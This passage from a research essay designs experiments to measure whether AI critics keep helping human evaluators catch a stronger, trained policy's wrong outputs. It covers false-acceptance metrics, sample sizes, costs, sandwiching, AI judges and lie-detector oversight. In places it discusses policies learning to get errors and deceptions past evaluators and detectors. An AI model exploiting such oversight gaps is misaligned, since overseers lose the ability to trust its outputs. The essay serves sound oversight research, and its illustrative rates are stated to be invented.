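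Equal numbers of training steps don't guarantee equal training pressure. Kenton and colleagues, for example, used a lower learning rate with a critic than without one. It would be fairer to save each policy at several points and compare versions at the same KL distance from their starting policy.

### The difference of differences

Write F for the false-acceptance rate. At each strength, the benefit of assistance is

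B = F(without critic) − F(with critic),

and the change in that benefit as the policy gets stronger is

D = B(strong) − B(weak).

The rates below are invented.

| | Weak policy | Medium policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance without a critic | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| False acceptance with a critic | 20% | 38% | 58% |
| Benefit of the critic, in points | 20 | 17 | 12 |

Here D = 12 − 20 = −8 points. The critic helps at every policy strength, so testing it with any one of these policies would show a success. But people with the critic accept 58% of the strong policy's wrong outputs, compared with 20% of the weak policy's.

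D doesn't have to be negative for evaluators to lose ground. Rearranging the definitions gives

rise in assisted error = rise in unassisted error − D.

In the table, assisted error rises by 30 − (−8) = 38 points. Suppose instead that people with the critic accepted only 40% of the strong policy's wrong outputs. The benefit would grow from 20 points to 30, so D would be +10, but assisted error would still double. Assistance prevents assisted error from rising only when D is at least as large as the rise in unassisted error. In this example, the critic would have to reduce error on the strong policy's outputs by 50 points, which would be hard.

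The choice of scale can change the answer too. In the second version of the example, the critic's benefit grows in percentage points, but the share of false acceptances it prevents falls from 50% to 43%. The researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the data. Percentage points seem better for the main result because they show how many more wrong outputs people catch out of every 100.

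They also need tasks that leave room for change in either direction. If unaided people accept only 10% of the weak policy's errors, a critic can lower that rate by at most 10 points, and D will probably be positive even with a mediocre critic.

The same subtraction works for training pressure. The critic's benefit on the trained version minus its benefit on the starting version shows how much training has reduced that benefit. The researchers should repeat the calculation with J (the acceptance rate for correct outputs minus the rate for wrong ones), so that wrongly rejected outputs count too.

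### Questions that suit every policy

Stronger policies tend to fail on harder questions, and answers to harder questions are harder to check. If the experiment uses each policy's own mistakes, D mixes the effect of the policy with the effect of the questions. Wen and colleagues addressed this by counting only questions that both versions got wrong, but comparing many policies this way requires a much larger pool of questions. If the strongest policy is wrong on 15% of questions, the researchers need at least 5,200 questions to find 780 that every policy gets wrong, and those will be unusually hard.

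Sampling several answers per question is more practical. The researchers can then keep the questions that every starting policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and weight them equally. Choosing questions the policies can sometimes solve also gives training correct answers to reinforce. The policy and the reward model must both receive everything the question depends on, unlike in the reading experiments with truncated stories. In the assisted arm, the reward model should also receive the critique, because it has to predict ratings from people who saw one.

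Errors in the answer key are a less obvious danger, because they can imitate the effect under study. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, and people accept 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones whichever policy wrote them. A weak policy that the key marks wrong on half the questions will have at most 4% of those marks by mistake, so its measured false-acceptance rate is at most

0.96 × 40% + 0.04 × 90% = 42%.

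For a strong policy that the key marks wrong on only 10% of questions, up to a fifth of the marks could be mistakes, and the measured rate could reach

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%.

The measured rate would rise by eight points even though people judge both policies equally well. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate. That threshold was reasonable for comparing people with models, but it would be much too loose here. Experts should recheck a sample of the answers marked wrong, especially those from the strongest policy.

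For programs, correctness should be judged by hidden tests that neither the critic nor the evaluators can see, on problems that no policy trained on. It would also help to ask evaluators where the first mistake is. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right. A judge who found a flaw in the reasoning might still have had to solve the problem, because the answer could be correct anyway. Solving the problem is harder than confirming a flaw, so judging only the final answer removes some of the advantage that a critic is supposed to give.

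### What the evaluators know

Evaluators will know whether they have a critic, but they shouldn't know which policy wrote an output or how it was trained. They should also get no feedback on their verdicts. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), an early test of AI assistance, participants saw the right answer after each question. This encouraged them to try different strategies, but people supervising a model on work without an answer key wouldn't get that feedback.

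People's expectations also matter. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 192 people answered two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. Each person got three questions that the model had answered correctly in advance and one that it had got wrong. People answered 71% of questions correctly, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong.

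If half the outputs in an experiment are wrong, evaluators don't have to judge many outputs to produce enough verdicts on wrong ones. But so many errors might also make evaluators more suspicious than they would be at work, where a strong policy is usually right. The best compromise is probably to keep the share of wrong outputs at one half in the main grid and add a few conditions with a realistic share. Those conditions require many more judgments. If one output in ten is wrong, people have to judge 7,800 outputs to produce 780 verdicts on wrong ones.

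Recchia and colleagues' transcripts also show why the outputs should be fixed in advance. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the wrong answer beforehand but argued for the correct one during the conversation, so those people had no wrong answer to detect.

Evaluators without a critic should get as much total time as those with one, including the time spent reading the critique. A pilot should try several time limits. If people catch nearly every error when they have an hour, the task only measures the effect of rushing. OpenAI acknowledged that its summarization task was not really difficult, since people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and called for much harder tasks. More time won't always help, though. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

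Handling data differently across conditions can also create a false result. Shi and colleagues found and corrected two such problems in their own study. On one dataset, leftover data gave the unassisted condition about seven verdicts per question and the assisted conditions about three. A majority of seven people is more often right than a majority of three, and this had reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because of their formatting but only 0.08% of the answers given with subtasks. They also withdrew two datasets partway through, and disclosed this because dropping data afterwards makes such results hard to reproduce. A preregistration should fix the number of verdicts per output and the rules for excluding data.

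### A critic that stays the same or improves

Developers would normally use their newest model as the critic, so the critic in the grid should be as strong as the policy. A second critic, no stronger than the weakest policy, would show how much of the result comes from the critic's improvement. The unassisted rates cancel, which leaves

D(improving critic) − D(fixed critic) = F(strong policy, fixed critic) − F(strong policy, improving critic).

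If people accepted 66% of the strong policy's errors with the old critic and 58% with the new one, the new critic would lower the acceptance rate by eight percentage points and raise D from −16 to −8.

The researchers should also score the verdicts the critic reaches without human evaluators. This takes little extra work and shows whether evaluators add anything or merely follow the critic. Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar audit of the critic and judge before anyone uses debate to produce training labels.

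### How many verdicts it takes

The number of wrong outputs needed in each condition is roughly

n = 7.85 · S / δ²,

where δ is the effect to detect and S is the sum of p(1 − p) over the conditions compared, with p the false-acceptance rate in each. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Near a rate of 50%, each condition adds 0.25 to the sum. Detecting a 10-point effect then takes the following numbers.

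| Comparison | Conditions | Wrong outputs per condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without a critic, one policy | 2 | About 390 | 780 |
| Change in the critic's benefit between two strengths | 4 | About 780 | 3,120 |
| How much training changes the benefit, compared between two strengths | 8 | About 1,560 | 12,480 |

Detecting a difference of differences takes twice as many outputs per condition as detecting a simple difference of the same size, and four times as many in total, because each of the four rates adds its own random error. Detecting the invented 8-point loss in the earlier example would take about 1,050 wrong outputs per condition.

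Existing studies are far too small for this. Wen and colleagues had about 100 wrong outputs per condition, which is enough to detect a simple difference of 20 points, but a difference of differences would have to be 28 points. Recchia and colleagues had 96 wrong model answers in each of their two main groups. They tested whether showing people arguments for both options changed the gap between people's responses to the model's right and wrong answers, and found no significant effect (p = 0.48). But their power calculation was for testing whether assisted people would beat the model, so the null result is only weak evidence about interactions of this kind.

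### Repeated raters and questions

The formula assumes that every verdict is independent. In practice some evaluators are lenient and some outputs fool nearly everyone. When verdicts come in groups of m, and two verdicts from the same group have correlation ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ.

If each person judges 40 wrong outputs in a single condition, and verdicts by the same person have a correlation of only 0.05, the number of verdicts required rises by a factor of 2.95, from 780 to about 2,300.

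The design can avoid most of this, because D can also be written as

D = [F(strong) − F(weak)] without critic − [F(strong) − F(weak)] with critic.

Each bracket compares two policies under the same form of help. If each evaluator judges outputs from both policies and either always or never has the critic, individual leniency largely cancels within the bracket. Unassisted evaluators also never see critiques that could teach them what to look for. Bowman and colleagues' participants worked both with and without assistance, answering all their assisted questions first.

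Extra verdicts on the same output help less than verdicts on new ones. If three people judge each output and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.4, the researchers need 1.8 times as many verdicts, or about 1,400 on 470 outputs instead of 780 on 780 outputs. The correlation between two evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming task was 0.63, but that included both correct and wrong programs. It was presumably lower for wrong programs alone.

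The analysis has to account for repeated measurements from the same participant and on the same question. Recchia and colleagues planned models with separate terms for each participant and question, but some failed to converge or gave degenerate fits, so they also reported simpler versions. Fitting the planned models to simulated data would reveal such a problem before anyone has paid a participant.

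Results also vary by chance between training runs, and adding evaluators doesn't reduce this variation. A policy may learn a trick in one run but not in another. With only one policy per condition, even a precise estimate of D describes only those policies. Three runs for each trained version would give at least a rough idea of the variation.

### What it would cost

The full grid needs 24 × 780 = 18,720 verdicts on wrong outputs and as many again on correct ones, or about 37,000. This is feasible, since Shi and colleagues collected 35,613. At ten minutes each, the verdicts would take 6,240 hours and cost about $125,000 at $20 an hour, the minimum that Bowman and colleagues' participants earned. If each review took 50 minutes, as in the CriticGPT study, they would cost over $600,000.

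Ratings for training would cost another $170,000. Wen and colleagues' task-specific reward model used 8,525 examples. Two kinds of approval at three strengths would require six sets of that size, or about 51,000 ratings at ten minutes each.

The computing would be cheap by an AI company's standards, at least with small models. Three trained versions at three strengths, with three runs each, would require 27 runs. In their ICLR Blogposts critique, Chandna and colleagues report that one run with an 8-billion-parameter model took about three days on eight processors. At that rate, an academic group that could do only one run at a time would need nearly three months, and longer with larger models.

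A much smaller experiment would still be worth doing. It would train a weak and a strong policy on assisted approval, then have people judge the outputs of both with and without the critic. This would take 3,120 verdicts on wrong outputs, or 520 hours at ten minutes each. It would show whether the critic helps people less with the stronger policy after both policies have trained against it, but not whether the training or the policy's strength was responsible.

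### Sandwiching

Researchers can also widen the capability gap by choosing weaker evaluators. In a sandwiching experiment, a model is better at a task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, using any technique they like but no help from the experts, who then check the results. For example, people without medical training might try to get sound health advice from a model, and doctors would then review it.

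In the full version that Bowman and colleagues describe, the non-experts can also train the model, and they stop when they believe it performs well. The researchers then compare it with a model trained under expert supervision. This resembles the assisted-approval row of the grid. In their own, simpler experiment, the model stayed fixed and existing answer keys replaced the experts. People scored 57% on difficult exam questions by themselves and 75% when they could talk to the model. The model's best score alone was 66%.

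Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed those data and found that, on the exam questions, assisted participants were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one turn. Some of the gain may therefore have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone detecting a mistake, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

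Bowman and colleagues also excluded two of their ten participants, whose unaided scores were higher than the model's. The design requires evaluators who are weaker than the model, but excluding people after seeing their scores can bias the result. A screening test on separate questions would avoid that.

Sandwiching would suit the grid as an additional comparison. First-year students, graduates and specialists could judge the same outputs, which requires no new training runs. This could show how much a critic helps people who know less, but not whether it would help them find a stronger model's subtler errors, because the errors in the outputs stay the same whoever judges them.

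### AI judges and planted errors

AI judges make it practical to run a large grid of experiments. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* describes training runs that combined Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with lie detectors at five levels of sensitivity. Larger models produced fewer deceptive responses that got past the detector. That trend is hopeful, but D requires the share of deceptions that the detector catches, and undetected deceptions can become less common because models deceive less often, even if that share doesn't rise.

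An AI judge can't show how people err, but it might help the researchers decide where to spend the money for human evaluators. They could run all 24 conditions with an AI judge, then have people judge the four or eight where its results were most informative. If D was similar for people and the AI judge in those conditions, the AI judge's results in the rest would be more believable. Agreement on individual verdicts would not be enough, because an AI judge could agree with people 85% of the time and still differ from them on the errors that training produces.

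Researchers know where each planted error is, but planted errors are a poor substitute for a policy's own mistakes because they don't get subtler as the policy improves or trains. For the same reason, they are useful as a control. If people catch 60% of a standard set of planted errors while judging the weak policy and only 45% while judging the strong one, the evaluators have become less careful, perhaps because they trust the better model. Part of any rise in false acceptance is then due to the evaluators rather than the outputs.

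### Work that nobody can grade

The experiment needs tasks with known answers, but assistance matters most on tasks without them. The UK AI Security Institute has called for research on using AI assistants or debate to reward models for work that people can't judge efficiently. Researchers can test these methods on mathematics and code, but they have to assume that the results carry over to work such as research plans.

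Experts could grade a sample of such work. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) suggests using handpicked experts who get the same training as ordinary raters, plus a warning about common biases. Their labels would be better than nothing but would leave out any errors the experts miss.

Suppose a weak policy makes 40 errors and experts find 30 of them. Ordinary evaluators accept half of those 30 and 90% of the 10 that experts miss. The actual false-acceptance rate is (15 + 9)/40 = 60%, but researchers measure 50% because they count only the errors experts found. A stronger policy also makes 40 errors, but experts find only 20. If ordinary evaluators accept the same share of each group, the actual rate rises to (10 + 18)/40 = 70%, while the measured rate stays at 50%.

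Later events can sometimes show that an evaluator's verdict was wrong, for example when a forecast fails, a program breaks or another laboratory can't reproduce a result. A developer could store the verdicts and score them when the outcomes are known. By then the developer would probably have trained a successor to the model, and many research plans and policy recommendations would never have a clear outcome.
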